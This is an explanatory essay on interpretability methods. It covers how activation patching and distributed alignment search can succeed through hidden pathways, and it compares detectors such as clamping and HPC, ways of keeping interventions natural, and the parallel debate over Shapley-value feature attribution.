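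This correction doesn't fix the test in the linear network. The output there depends on only one direction, (0, 2, 1), so the connected part of the supposedly illusory v points the same way as the connected part of h3. Both keep their full effect with rescaling, while v keeps 40% and h3 only 20% without it. GPT-2 small's MLP has up to 768 connected directions, so the test can distinguish between learned directions there.

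Wu and colleagues' other argument about this network is more persuasive. Its output can be rewritten as

2 × h2 + h3 = (h1 + h2) + (h2 − h1) + h3

which on natural inputs is x − x + x. On this description the network holds two positive copies of the input and one negative copy. Patching along v replaces the first copy and gives 5 − 1 + 1 = 5, while patching h3 replaces the last and gives 1 − 1 + 5 = 5. Both patches find a real copy, and neither description fits the network's natural behaviour better than the other.

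Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in their linear network, because the axes can be rotated so that v becomes the faithful direction and the other two become disconnected and dormant. They reply that a comparable rotation in a transformer would have to mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream. Since attention heads and MLPs appear to do different jobs, they expect the mixed description to explain the model less well.

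The layer 8 MLP could in principle contain two signals about name position that cancel, in which case replacing the whole activation would miss both. Makelov and colleagues tested whether finding a successful direction is good evidence for such signals. They gave an MLP random weights, scaled to produce outputs of normal size, and learned a direction in it. They then took the change this direction caused in the random MLP's output and added it to the real layer's output. This lowered the logit difference even more than the direction in the trained MLP did. The trained layer may still contain cancelling signals, but finding such a direction is hardly evidence for them, because a layer that has learned nothing contains one too.

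### Disputes over the measurements

Wu and colleagues also doubt that the experiments found anything worth explaining. The MLP direction changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of prompts. They regard this as a failed search, and report a rate of around 85% for a DAS study of a larger model, Alpaca. They warn that a fractional drop in logit difference can look large while the behaviour barely changes. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference drops by about 50%.

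That warning doesn't apply to the typical IOI prompt, where the logit difference starts at about 3.3. A 46.7% drop is about 1.5, which reduces the odds in favour of the right name by a factor of nearly five. Makelov and colleagues add that several heads carry the position signal, so one component could matter without changing the answer by itself. But the low percentage limits the practical danger here, since a researcher who required a patch to change the answer would have rejected the MLP direction.

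When Wu and colleagues repeated the search with 200 pairs of prompts, they got almost the same percentages, 4% for the MLP and about 70% for the residual stream after layer 8. They conclude that the MLP activations carry hardly any information about name position, but Makelov and colleagues found that the disconnected part of the direction clearly separates the two name orders. The information is therefore present, but the layer's output matrix discards it.

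Wu and colleagues object that a correlation between activations and a concept can't establish what the activations do. That is true, but the correlation is needed here only to show that the disconnected part varies with name order. The weights establish that this part has no effect.

The objections to the factual recall experiment are stronger. Makelov and colleagues learned a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction can only support the hypothesis that the model returns the answer from the other prompt, which is too simple to be interesting. The direction also probably wouldn't work for other facts. The experiment shows how easily a search can change one answer, but it doesn't show that a carefully trained and tested DAS direction would mislead anyone. The IOI experiment avoids this criticism because it used new names and a new template.

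Wu and colleagues are right that a direction can be valid even if part of it is disconnected, and that one network can have several correct descriptions. But the IOI results show that a patch can have the predicted effect, even on new prompts, when the patched layer plays little part in the normal computation. This conclusion rests on several results together, especially the small effect of replacing the whole MLP and the patch's success with random weights.

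### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS only rotates the activation before patching it, which limits how far the search can go in producing the desired output. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without this limit. They allowed any invertible map from activations to a new set of coordinates, and proved that every algorithm for a task then matches every network, given five assumptions:

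- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to represent the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

A simple case shows why such a match exists. Suppose the algorithm has one variable, and the map gives input p the coordinates (0, p) and input q the coordinates (1, q). Patching the variable from q into p gives (1, p), which belongs to no input. To continue the run, the researcher must translate these coordinates back into an activation, and can choose a map that translates them into one that produces the output the algorithm predicts. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists. The correct answer then comes from the map, and the patched state may have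 nothing to do with the network's normal computation.

Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting. Such a map might not be learnable from limited data, and it might not work on new inputs. They therefore trained flexible maps on real networks and measured how often the patched output matched the algorithm's prediction on held-out examples. For IOI, they used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm's single variable represented whether the two names appeared in the same order in both clauses or in reverse order in the second.

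The match between model and algorithm was perfect at every model size, even when the weights were random. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. The largest began to learn it after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training. When the map was limited to rotations, the match approached perfection only once the model was fully trained.

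The flexible maps did not fit everything in practice. In a smaller network that compared two pairs of inputs, they reached over 80% for an algorithm that first checks whether each pair is equal, even though the network's weights were random. For an algorithm that copies the first input and computes the answer from it, they stayed at around 50%, even when the network was trained. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to maps that were still too small.

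These results suggest that maps need to be restricted to rotations, but a rotation could miss concepts stored in non-linear form. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks store some concepts this way, and they know of no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be. Restricting maps to rotations doesn't rule out hidden pathways either, since the MLP direction in GPT-2 small came from an ordinary rotation. One possible guide is how complex a map has to be to succeed. As the largest Pythia model learned the task, maps with only one or two layers also came to match the algorithm perfectly, which suggests that training had made the variable easier to find.

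## Detecting reliance on hidden pathways

Makelov and colleagues needed a series of experiments to argue that one direction in GPT-2 small worked through a hidden pathway, and Wu and colleagues still disputed their conclusion. No one could check the answer directly, because training a network leaves no record of which computations it uses for which task. This also makes it hard to evaluate any test for hidden pathways, since researchers can't tell when its results are wrong.

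In a September 2026 preprint, Liu and Chen get around this problem by adding hidden pathways to language models, then switching them off to see which interventions depended on them. They ran 1,405,500 interventions on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), two Pythia models (1.4 billion and 6.9 billion), and Qwen2.5-7B. That total includes runs on unmodified models, where this check isn't possible.

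### Planting a pathway

The models had two tasks. In the subject–verb agreement task, they should continue a prompt such as "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is". In the gender task, they should continue "The king from Paris said that" with "he" rather than "she". Each intervention changes the residual stream at one token, using information from prompts that call for the other answer. It succeeds if the model switches to that answer.

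A planted pathway consists of 24 artificial neurons located two or four layers after the intervention. Each one computes

a = ReLU(p − b)

where p is the projection of that layer's MLP input on a chosen direction, and b is slightly above the highest value of p on any benchmark prompt. Suppose p never exceeds 2.0 on these prompts, its standard deviation is 0.5 and b is 2.2. The neuron then returns 0 on every benchmark prompt, and the model behaves as it did before. If an intervention raises p to 2.7, the neuron becomes active. Liu and Chen set the strength so that exceeding the threshold by one standard deviation changes the logit difference by about 3.

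Half of the neurons read directions in which natural activations vary a lot, so an intervention can trigger them by overshooting, while the other half read directions in which natural activations hardly vary. Some of the neurons promote the answer that normally goes with their input direction, so an intervention can produce the expected answer for the wrong reason.

There are four families of pathways, which differ in where the neurons send their output.

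| Family | Where the output goes | What is unnatural |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Directly to the scores of output words | New neurons become active |
| Hijack | Into one existing neuron | That neuron can leave its natural range |
| Distributed | Into 64 existing neurons | Those neurons can leave their natural ranges |
| In-range | Into 128 existing neurons, each kept within its natural range | Only the combination |

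The researchers label an intervention by repeating it with the pathways switched off. Suppose the new answer leads by 2 with the pathways on. If it trails by 1 with them off, the intervention is a wrong-mechanism success. If it leads by 0.5 with them off, the intervention succeeds without the pathways, but they supplied 1.5 of the original 2. Liu and Chen call an intervention pathway-dominated when the pathways supply more than half of the lead.

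These labels are exact only for the planted pathways. If the original model already contained a hidden pathway, an intervention that worked through it would count as genuine. A planted pathway might also become active on ordinary text outside the benchmark, because the researchers set its threshold on templated prompts.

### Clamping neurons to their natural range

Liu and Chen's detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), doesn't use the labels. It needs only the model and a set of natural prompts, and works as follows:

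1. Run the model on natural prompts and record the range of each later MLP neuron at the final token, separately for each answer. The range runs from the 0.1 to the 99.9 percentile.
2. Apply the intervention and note which answer the model gives.
3. Apply the intervention again, but move any later neuron that leaves its range for that answer back to the nearest end of the range. Do this layer by layer, so that each layer receives the corrected values from the one before.
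4. Measure how much of the answer's lead has disappeared.

If D is the answer's lead after the intervention, C its lead with clamping, and m the median lead on natural prompts, then

HPC = max(0, D − C) / m

With a lead of 4 after the intervention, 1 after clamping and 3 on a typical natural prompt, HPC is 1. The intervention depended on unusual activity for 3 of its lead of 4, which equals the model's entire lead on a typical natural prompt.

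In the four-number network from the previous section, clamping distinguishes the two altered states, which projection onto the convex hull did not. The first state got its whole score of 0.5 from u3, and the second got its 0.25 from u1. On natural A states, u1 stays between 0 and 0.25, u2 between 0 and 0.5, and u3 at 0. Clamping therefore removes the first state's whole score and leaves the second unchanged.

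### Two simpler rules

Grant and colleagues propose a different test, Algorithm 1, in an appendix to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Like local PCA distance, it fits a flat surface to the nearest natural states of the intended class. The part of the altered state that lies off this surface is the divergence v. The algorithm then adds v to a set of natural states and measures how much the output changes. If the largest change is below a chosen tolerance, the divergence counts as harmless.

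In the four-number network, v is (0, 0, 0, −0.5) for the first altered state and (0, 0, 0, 0.5) for the second. Adding these to the natural states changes the score by up to 0.5 and 0.25, respectively, so with a small tolerance the algorithm classifies both divergences as harmful. It detects whether a divergence affects the output, but not whether the effect depends on a normally silent unit. Grant and colleagues recommend the algorithm only where every divergence with an effect counts as harmful, and warn that it can miss effects that appear only in other contexts.

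The *reward-lens* library uses a second threshold alongside its Mahalanobis distance cut-off of 2. It classifies a divergence beyond the cut-off as pernicious if the patch also changes the reward model's score by at least 10% of the original score difference between the preferred and rejected answers, and as harmless otherwise. It then calculates a reliability score, 1 minus the share of components with pernicious patches, and flags any experiment that scores below 0.7.

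| Test | Altered state that uses silent u3 | Altered state that uses familiar u1 |
|---|---|---|
| Clamping | Removes all of the score | Removes nothing |
| Algorithm 1 | Harmful | Harmful |
| reward-lens rule | Not divergent | Not divergent |

The library's rule misses the first altered state because all four natural states and both altered states lie at the same Mahalanobis distance, √3 (about 1.73), from the natural states' average. With long vectors, the cut-off flags almost everything, so the rule classifies any patch with a sizeable effect as pernicious, even though patching a component that matters should have a sizeable effect. If patches to 20 of a model's 64 attention and MLP layers had such effects, the reliability score would be 0.69 and the library would flag the experiment.

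Algorithm 1 is better in this respect because it measures the effect of the divergent part of a patch separately from the rest. The paper on the library describes its check as only a partial mitigation.

### How well the tests work

Liu and Chen compare tests on the planted pathways by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. If two wrong-mechanism successes score 3 and 1 and two genuine ones score 2 and 0, the wrong-mechanism success scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a test that tends to rank genuine successes as more suspicious gives less than 0.5.

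The table shows the range of average AUROCs across the four models and two tasks, counting only successful interventions. The later-layer measure is the share of activity in those layers that lies outside the usual directions of variation.

| Test | Single neurons are unusual (silent, hijack, distributed) | Only the combination is unusual (in-range) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
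| Local PCA distance | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Algorithm 1 | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Unusual activity in later layers | 0.57–0.94 | 0.35–0.91 |
| Clamping | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Projection, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Nearest-neighbour and local PCA distances at the patched site are often worse than guessing at telling genuine successes from wrong-mechanism ones, because the wrong-mechanism successes tend to lie closer to natural states. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway can tip the decision after a small change, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. The same distances do better, scoring 0.53 to 0.84, at picking out pathway-dominated interventions among all interventions, including failures. But they are misleading for a researcher who has obtained the predicted answer and wants to know whether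 that success is genuine.

Clamping does well when single neurons leave their range, but this is partly because of how the benchmark is built. For the silent family, clamping sets the planted neurons back to 0, which is almost the same as switching them off, the operation that produces the label. Liu and Chen therefore treat these results as a sanity check and the in-range family as the real test.

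On in-range pathways, clamping scores only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. In GPT-2 small, it scores 0.94 on subject–verb agreement but 0.54 on gender. Clamping can fail because it limits each unit separately. In the four-number network, u1 and u2 are never active together on natural inputs. But if an intervention produced u1 = 0.25 and u2 = 0.5 together, each value would be within its natural range, so clamping would leave the score at 0.75.

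One remedy is to move the later activations towards natural combinations before clamping them. In this example, the natural A states are (0.25, 0, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0), and projecting (0.25, 0.5, 0) onto the line between them gives (0.05, 0.4, 0). The score drops from 0.75 to 0.45, which reveals the unusual combination. Liu and Chen do something similar in each layer, using the 30 nearest natural activations that led to the same answer. This raises the scores for in-range pathways to between 0.73 and 0.85 in the Pythia models and to 0.85 for Qwen on subject–verb agreement. For Qwen on gender, the score reaches only 0.48, no better than guessing.

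Even the favourable scores are less certain than they look, because they are averages across experimental settings, some with as few as five wrong-mechanism successes. When Liu and Chen ranked the interventions within each setting and pooled them, the scores for clamping on GPT-2's gender task fell from 0.83–0.87 to 0.68–0.77 for the three easier families. They also repeated one GPT-2 setting with the same code on a different graphics processor. Wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 out of 1,024 to 66 out of 853, and the AUROC for clamping fell from 0.86 to 0.76.

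### Searches that end up in hidden pathways

A simple patch can reach a hidden pathway only by accident, but distributed alignment search (DAS) could find such pathways systematically.

When the researchers trained DAS on models with silent, hijack or distributed pathways, 81% to 100% of its successes on the gender task were pathway-dominated, depending on the model and family. On subject–verb agreement, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 small, 17% to 26% in the smaller Pythia model, 46% to 47% in the larger one and 47% to 76% in Qwen. DAS used in-range pathways less, with shares of 6% to 38% across both tasks.

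Patching can rely on planted pathways even when the directions were learned without them. The researchers also learned directions in the unmodified models, then patched along them at 0.2 to 4 times the normal strength with the pathways in place. On the gender task, 31% to 77% of the successes were pathway-dominated for the three easier families.

These figures depend on how strong the planted pathways are. A pathway neuron that moves the logit difference by 3 after a modest overshoot gives DAS an easy shortcut. The experiment is good evidence that DAS will use such a shortcut, but it can't show how often training produces one.

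Liu and Chen also used a restricted version of DAS, which can't use the direction that DAS found in the unmodified model or the 32 directions in which activations at the patched site vary most. If the excluded directions contain all the genuine information, any remaining success must come from somewhere else. On GPT-2's gender task, restricted DAS still succeeded on 12% to 26% of examples with the three easier families, and all these successes were pathway-dominated. This reproduces the effect that Makelov and colleagues described, but with a known pathway. On subject–verb agreement in the Pythia models, only 20% to 51% of the successes were pathway-dominated, probably because some of the genuine information lies outside the excluded directions.

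A penalty during training can steer DAS away from the planted pathways. It uses the measure of unusual activity in later layers:

total loss = DAS loss + 5 × average share of later activity outside the natural directions

The natural directions come from prompts whose correct answer is the one the patch should produce. In GPT-2 small, the penalty reduced the success rate on gender from 94–98% to 87–89% for the three easier families. The pathway-dominated share of successes fell from nearly all to under 5%. So DAS could produce the answer through the model's own mechanism almost as often, but nothing in its objective favored that mechanism without the penalty.

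The penalty was much less useful for restricted DAS. It cut the success rate from 66% to 17% with hijack pathways, but only from 52.5% to 41% with silent pathways, and in both cases every remaining success was pathway-dominated. When the search cannot access the genuine mechanism, the penalty makes false successes rarer but does not make the remaining ones more trustworthy. Liu and Chen tested the penalty only on GPT-2 small.

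### Unmodified models

Liu and Chen looked for naturally occurring hidden pathways by counting successful interventions with an HPC above 1 in unmodified models, this time including the IOI task. The share was at most 0.8% in every model and task for whole-activation patches, mean-difference patching and unrestricted DAS.

Restricted DAS gave a different result in Qwen. The table shows its results when the researchers excluded only the direction of greatest variation and the direction ordinary DAS had found.

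| Model | Task | Average success rate | Successes | HPC above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | Gender | 30.4% | 780 | 0 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Subject–verb agreement | 32.7% | 841 | 0 |
| Pythia 6.9B | IOI | 23.8% | 611 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gender | 2.8% | 71 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Subject–verb agreement | 6.0% | 154 | 49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | IOI | 8.0% | 206 | 0 |

In Qwen, 49 of 154 successes on subject–verb agreement (about 32%) depended heavily on unusual activity. Excluding the top four directions instead of one gave 47 of 155 (about 30%). All of these cases came from interventions at the final token in layer 20, where whole-activation patches produced none.

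Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because there is no planted pathway to confirm them. The intervention might have driven the normal mechanism too hard. The suspicious cases involve neurons that are active on natural prompts but exceed their usual range, not neurons that are normally silent. The answers in these cases also have larger leads than those from whole-activation patches at the same place. If an answer leads by five times the usual amount and clamping reduces the lead to three times, HPC is 2, but the answer stays the same. A high HPC therefore doesn't show that the intervention would have failed without the unusual activity. Later components might also react to the clamping itself, which would make the dependence look larger or smaller than it is.

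The low rates elsewhere need just as much caution. As a positive control, Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to wrong-mechanism successes in models with planted pathways. It flagged 80% to 94% of those that used silent, hijack or distributed pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range ones. If 30% of all successful interventions in an unmodified model worked through in-range pathways, a 2.6% detection rate would flag about 0.8% of successes, which is the highest rate found for standard interventions. The result is therefore good evidence that these interventions rarely depend on single neurons leaving their range, but hardly any evidence about whether they depend on unnatural combinations of in-range values.

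The check also covers only MLP neurons at the final token, and in the two largest models it covers only every second MLP layer after the patched site. It would miss a hidden pathway that runs through attention heads or ends at another token.

Stronger interventions might give different results. Liu and Chen's mean-difference patches were at most five times the average difference between the two classes. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered two unmodified models, one Qwen and one Llama. Their steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the median change in activation between natural source and target runs, and produced 54% and 82% of their reference effect. At the natural length, steering had little effect. They conclude that steering can succeed without recreating the state the model normally uses for the task.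 They didn't test for hidden pathways, but at such strengths later neurons seem much more likely to leave their natural ranges than in Liu and Chen's experiments.

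## Restricting interventions to natural states

If an unnatural state can produce the right answer through the wrong computation, an obvious remedy is to keep altered states natural. Several methods attempt this, some by keeping the prompts, the inserted value or the combination of values natural, and others only by limiting the distance from ordinary activations. Optimal ablation doesn't, since it uses the constant that does the least damage whether or not the component ever takes that value.

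### Prompt pairs that differ in one word

The simplest precaution is to patch between prompts that are as similar as possible. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, pairs "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "The Colosseum is in".

Both prompts are ordinary text, so both runs are natural, and so is the inserted value. Using closely matched prompts also limits what the patch can disturb. In the IOI pair, only the second "Mary" changes to "John". Attention heads use only the current and earlier positions, so every activation before that word is identical in the two runs, and patching those activations changes nothing.

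Similar prompts also reduce the interaction effect. If a closer pair of prompts halves both the change in the component and the change in the rest of the network, the interaction effect falls to about a quarter, while the component's own effect falls only to about half.

The patched run still combines activations from two prompts, though, and can reach an unnatural state such as (1, 1) in the two-number network.

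### Resampling only what a hypothesis permits

In 2022, Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed a more systematic procedure in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*. The researcher writes down a hypothesis about what each part of the network represents, then makes every replacement that should be harmless if the hypothesis is true. If the model's performance falls, the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete. Kousar and Zia credit this work with making resample ablation a common alternative to mean ablation.

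One example is a network that receives three numbers. According to the hypothesis, part A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, part B checks whether the second does, and part D reports whether at least one check succeeded. The third number and a further part, C, supposedly don't matter. This permits two kinds of replacement:

- A part with a meaning can take its activation from any input that gives it the same meaning. On the input (5, 6, 7), A can take its value from (8, 0, 4), because both first numbers exceed 3.
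- A part without a meaning can take its activation from any input at all.

The algorithm applies both rules repeatedly, working back from the output. Suppose it starts with (5, 6, 7), on which D should be true. It picks a random input on which D is also true, say (8, 0, 4). On that input A is true and B is false, so it picks another input with a first number above 3 for A, and one with a second number of at most 3 for B. It takes C from a random input. Within A, only the first number has to come from the input chosen for A, so the other two come from a different input. The network should still output "true".

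Redwood Research prefers resampling to zero or mean ablation because researchers who call a component unimportant usually mean that it carries no information relevant to the task, even if later layers use its output. A resampled activation keeps all the usual properties of the component's activations except their connection with the current input.

The researchers tested the method on a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. They scored each hypothesis on a scale where 100% is the loss of the unaltered model and 0% is the loss after shuffling the correct labels. Their hypothesis named three attention heads that pass information to the output. The score was 88% when the hypothesis also specified what two of these heads depend on, 84% when it specified this only for the third, and 72% when it specified this for all three.

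They also studied induction in a two-layer model, where a head predicts B after A if "A B" appeared earlier in the text. A simple hypothesis about which information these heads use recovered only 35% of the performance. Adding several pathways to the hypothesis raised this to 86%.

Other researchers disagree about whether causal scrubbing keeps states natural. Liu and Chen describe it as a way to keep tests on-distribution, while *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* lists it among methods that deliberately create divergent states. Both descriptions are partly right. When D receives values from A and B, the meanings true and false both come from one real input, (8, 0, 4), so their combination is natural. But the activations that carry those meanings come from different inputs and may never have occurred together. Tests of the most detailed hypothesis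 about parentheses combined up to 51 inputs in a single run.

The hypothesis therefore determines whether replacements keep the network in natural states. If a researcher claims that both numbers in the two-number network represent which input is present, every replacement leaves the network in (1, 0) or (0, 1). If the researcher claims that the second number doesn't matter, half of the runs on the first input reach (1, 1) and return 5. This second claim is false anyway, but the normally silent ReLU makes it look much worse than it is.

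The 72% is ambiguous in the same way. Redwood Research interprets the missing 28% as a sign that the hypothesis is subtly wrong. This is correct under the method's logic, because a complete hypothesis would include every correlation that matters. But breaking a correlation may matter only because it activates something the network never uses on real inputs.

Breaking a correlation can also make a false hypothesis look better. Suppose two components add the same random error to the output, with a variance of 1. Together they add twice that error, with a variance of 4. If the hypothesis omits the connection and the algorithm samples the two errors from different inputs, the variance of their sum is only 2, and the altered model is more accurate than the real one. The researchers suggest letting an adversary add details to the hypothesis to see whether any of them changes the score.

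Causal scrubbing also can't test a claim about inputs with some property if only one input in the dataset has that property, and it can't distinguish two features that are perfectly correlated in the dataset.

Some months after publication, one of the researchers wrote that he no longer knew how to interpret the percentages. In another comment, Buck Shlegeris said he still considered the measure the most reasonable one available, but thought the work's main contribution was its negative results, which led the group to give up interpretability research. He suspected that others had ignored the method partly because it makes explanations look bad.

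### Training patches to stay near natural activations

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which direction to patch, so researchers can add a preference for natural states to its training. Grant and colleagues do this with a counterfactual latent loss. For each patch, they collect natural activations in which the hypothesis's variables have the values that the patch should produce. The average of these activations is the target t, and the loss for an altered activation ĥ is

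CL loss = ½ × ‖ĥ − t‖² − ½ × cosine similarity of ĥ and t

The loss falls as the altered activation gets closer to the target in position and direction. They then minimise

total loss = ε × CL loss + DAS loss

where ε sets how much weight naturalness gets against producing the predicted output. In their 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, small values of ε reduced the earth mover's distance between natural and altered activations without reducing how often patches produced the predicted answer.

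They also tested a modified loss that compares only the part of the activation carrying each variable. They simulated activations with two meaningful features, one with two values and one with five, plus 16 dimensions of noise. They trained a small network to tell the ten combinations apart, then learned the patching directions either from its outputs alone or from the modified loss alone. Using the modified loss instead of the outputs reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed at almost 100%.

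Directions learned with the modified loss were also more accurate on classes that weren't used to learn them. The researchers divided the ten classes into a dense cluster and a sparse one, trained a network and learned directions on one cluster, and tested the directions on the other. Across their runs, the distance measured in training accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the other cluster.

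Because the modified loss doesn't use the network's outputs, it can't reward a direction for reaching the right answer through a hidden pathway. This is an advantage over ordinary DAS, but the researchers have shown it only for a small network with simulated activations.

Grant and colleagues stress that a hidden pathway can still be active when divergence is smaller. In their four-number network, a mean-difference patch gives either (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which activates the normally silent unit, or (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5), which activates a familiar one. Both states lie 0.5 away from the target, the average class A state (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and have the same cosine similarity with it, 0.93, so they have the same loss, −0.34. Liu and Chen object more generally that the loss shrinks all divergence rather than targeting the harmful part, so they penalise unusual activity in later layers instead.

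The target can also be a poor choice, because this network doesn't assign the average class A state to class A. Matching the target perfectly would therefore make the patch fail, as projection onto the convex hull did.

### Projecting altered activations back

An average is a crude description of natural activations. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, to learn the whole distribution of a language model's activations. They used one billion residual-stream activations from web text as training data.

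During training, the researchers mix a natural activation z with random noise n:

z(t) = (1 − t) × z + t × n

where t runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (only noise). The diffusion model learns to predict the difference n − z from the mixture, so it can remove the noise in small steps. To correct an altered activation, the researchers mix it half and half with noise (t = 0.5) and let the model remove the noise in 20 steps. The noise blurs the unusual details, and the model fills them in with typical ones. A larger t allows more correction but erases more of the original.

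Luo and colleagues used this to repair the damage from strong steering, which often makes a model repeat itself or produce nonsense. Across several tests, the correction gave more fluent text for the same strength of the intended concept. For example, when they steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model towards an evil persona, a strength of 3 with the correction gave the same fluency score as a strength of 2 without it.

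To check whether the generated activations were realistic, they used the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets of activations. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the distance from real activations was 0.53 for generated activations and 1.99 for reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder. The distance between two samples of real activations was 0.22. This is encouraging, but the measure can't detect every unnatural combination. For example, if the only natural states are (1, 0) and (0, 1), a normal distribution along the line through them could have the same mean and covariance as they do. Its Fréchet distance from them would then be 0, even though almost none of its points occur naturally.

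Luo and colleagues' model handles one token and one layer at a time, so it ensures that an activation is natural at that location but not that it fits with the activations at other tokens. Its reference for what is natural is also general web text, and a state that is ordinary there may never arise in the task under study.

They tested the method on steering, which aims to produce fluent text with a chosen property, but not on ablation. Fluent text shows that the model still works, but the model may not have produced it in its usual way. Applying the correction even to unaltered activations from the 8-billion-parameter model raised its prediction loss by 0.05, so an ablation study would have to separate that increase from the effect of the ablation.

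### Flagging unnatural patches

Some researchers leave the altered state unchanged and report when it looks unnatural. The *reward-lens* library does this, but it applies its Mahalanobis cut-off to each component separately, so it can miss an unnatural combination. In the two-number network, each number has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so in the patched state (1, 1) each is one standard deviation from its average. If the two numbers belong to different components, the library flags neither, because its cut-off is 2.

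The library's documentation also cites Grant and colleagues as finding that many large patch effects are spurious. They measured how far altered activations diverge and built examples of spurious effects, but didn't measure how often such effects occur.

### Two variables that never differ

All these methods assume that natural states provide a better test. The main argument against restricting interventions to them is that researchers sometimes need an unnatural state to find out which of two correlated variables a network uses, as the limits of backtracking counterfactuals showed.

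Let x1 and x2 be two variables inside a network, each 0 or 1 with equal chance and always equal to each other, and let the output be x1. On an input where both are 1, the output is 1. If we resample x2 alone, the state is (1, 1) or (1, 0) and the output is still 1, which correctly shows that x2 has no effect.

Suppose we instead change x2 only in ways that keep the state natural. Whenever x2 becomes 0, x1 must also become 0, so the state is (1, 1) or (0, 0) and the average output falls from 1 to 0.5. Now x2 appears to matter, although the network ignores it. Projection has the same problem. If we set x2 to 0 and then project (1, 0) onto a natural state, we either return to (1, 1), which undoes the intervention, or move to (0, 0), which also changes x1.

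The reverse problem arises if the network adds 100 to x1 whenever x1 and x2 differ. They never differ on natural inputs, so its behaviour there is unchanged. But if we resample x2 alone, the output is 1 half the time and 101 half the time, so the average rises from 1 to 51.

| Output of the network | Average after resampling x2 alone | Average after changing x2 only in natural ways |
|---|---|---|
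| x1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| x2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1, plus 100 if x1 and x2 differ | 51 | 0.5 |

The last column is the same for all three networks. Any test that uses only outputs from natural states must give the same result for all three, so if it correctly shows that x2 is irrelevant in the first network, it must wrongly show that x2 is irrelevant in the second.

The resampling results differ, but they depend on behaviour that training on natural inputs never constrained. If the network added 1,000 instead of 100, the average would be 501, but the network would behave the same in normal operation.

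### The same dispute in feature attribution

Researchers in feature attribution have argued about this problem since at least 2019. They study how much each input to a model contributed to one prediction, such as how much an applicant's age contributed to a credit score. Liu and Chen, as well as Kousar and Zia, mention that feature attribution methods also push models off-distribution.

Many attribution methods use Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. The method adds the features one at a time, records how much each changes the prediction, and averages over all possible orders. With two features, the credit for x2 is

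½ × [v(x2) − v(none)] + ½ × [v(x1, x2) − v(x1)]

where v is the model's average output when only the listed features are known. A model can't run with a feature missing, so researchers must fill in a value. They can draw it from the whole dataset, whatever the known features are, or only from cases that match the known features. The choice corresponds to resampling x2 alone or changing it only in natural ways.

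The theory behind SHAP, a popular software package, required drawing values from matching cases. These are hard to sample, so the package drew values from the whole dataset as an approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation was right and the theory wrong. They wrote the paper partly to discourage others from changing the software to fit the theory.

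Their main example is the network whose output is x1. At (1, 1), v(none) is 0.5, and v(x1) and v(x1, x2) are both 1. With matching cases, every case where x2 is 1 also has x1 equal to 1, so v(x2) is 1. The credit for x2 is then ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0 = 0.25. With independent replacement, v(x2) stays at 0.5 and the credit is 0.

Janzing and colleagues justify independent replacement with Pearl's distinction between observing a value and setting it. They separate an applicant's real characteristics from the numbers someone enters into the model. Age and income may be connected in the world, but changing the number in the age field doesn't change the one in the income field. The entered numbers cause the prediction, so a researcher can change one and leave the others alone, even if no real applicant has that combination.

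Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) disagree in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. They argue that a model's outputs on impossible inputs may be meaningless because those inputs lie outside the range it was trained on. They credit Hooker and Mentch (2019) with documenting this problem. They also prove that models with identical behaviour on all real data can receive different explanations. For example, if x1 always equals x2 in real data, adding a multiple of x1 − x2 to a model changes none of its predictions on that data.

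The next table compares the credit for x2 at (1, 1) in models that behave identically whenever x1 equals x2.

| Output of the model | Credit with independent replacement | Credit with matching cases |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| x2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| x1, plus 100 if x1 and x2 differ | 0 | 0.25 |
| x1, plus 100 only if x1 is 1 and x2 is 0 | −25 | 0.25 |
| 101 × x1 − 100 × x2 | −50 | 0.25 |

The credit of 0 in the third row is a coincidence. Adding x2 first raises the average output by 50 and adding it last lowers it by 50, so the two changes average to 0. If the model penalises only one of the two impossible states, the changes no longer cancel and the credit is −25.

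### Evidence from real and simulated data

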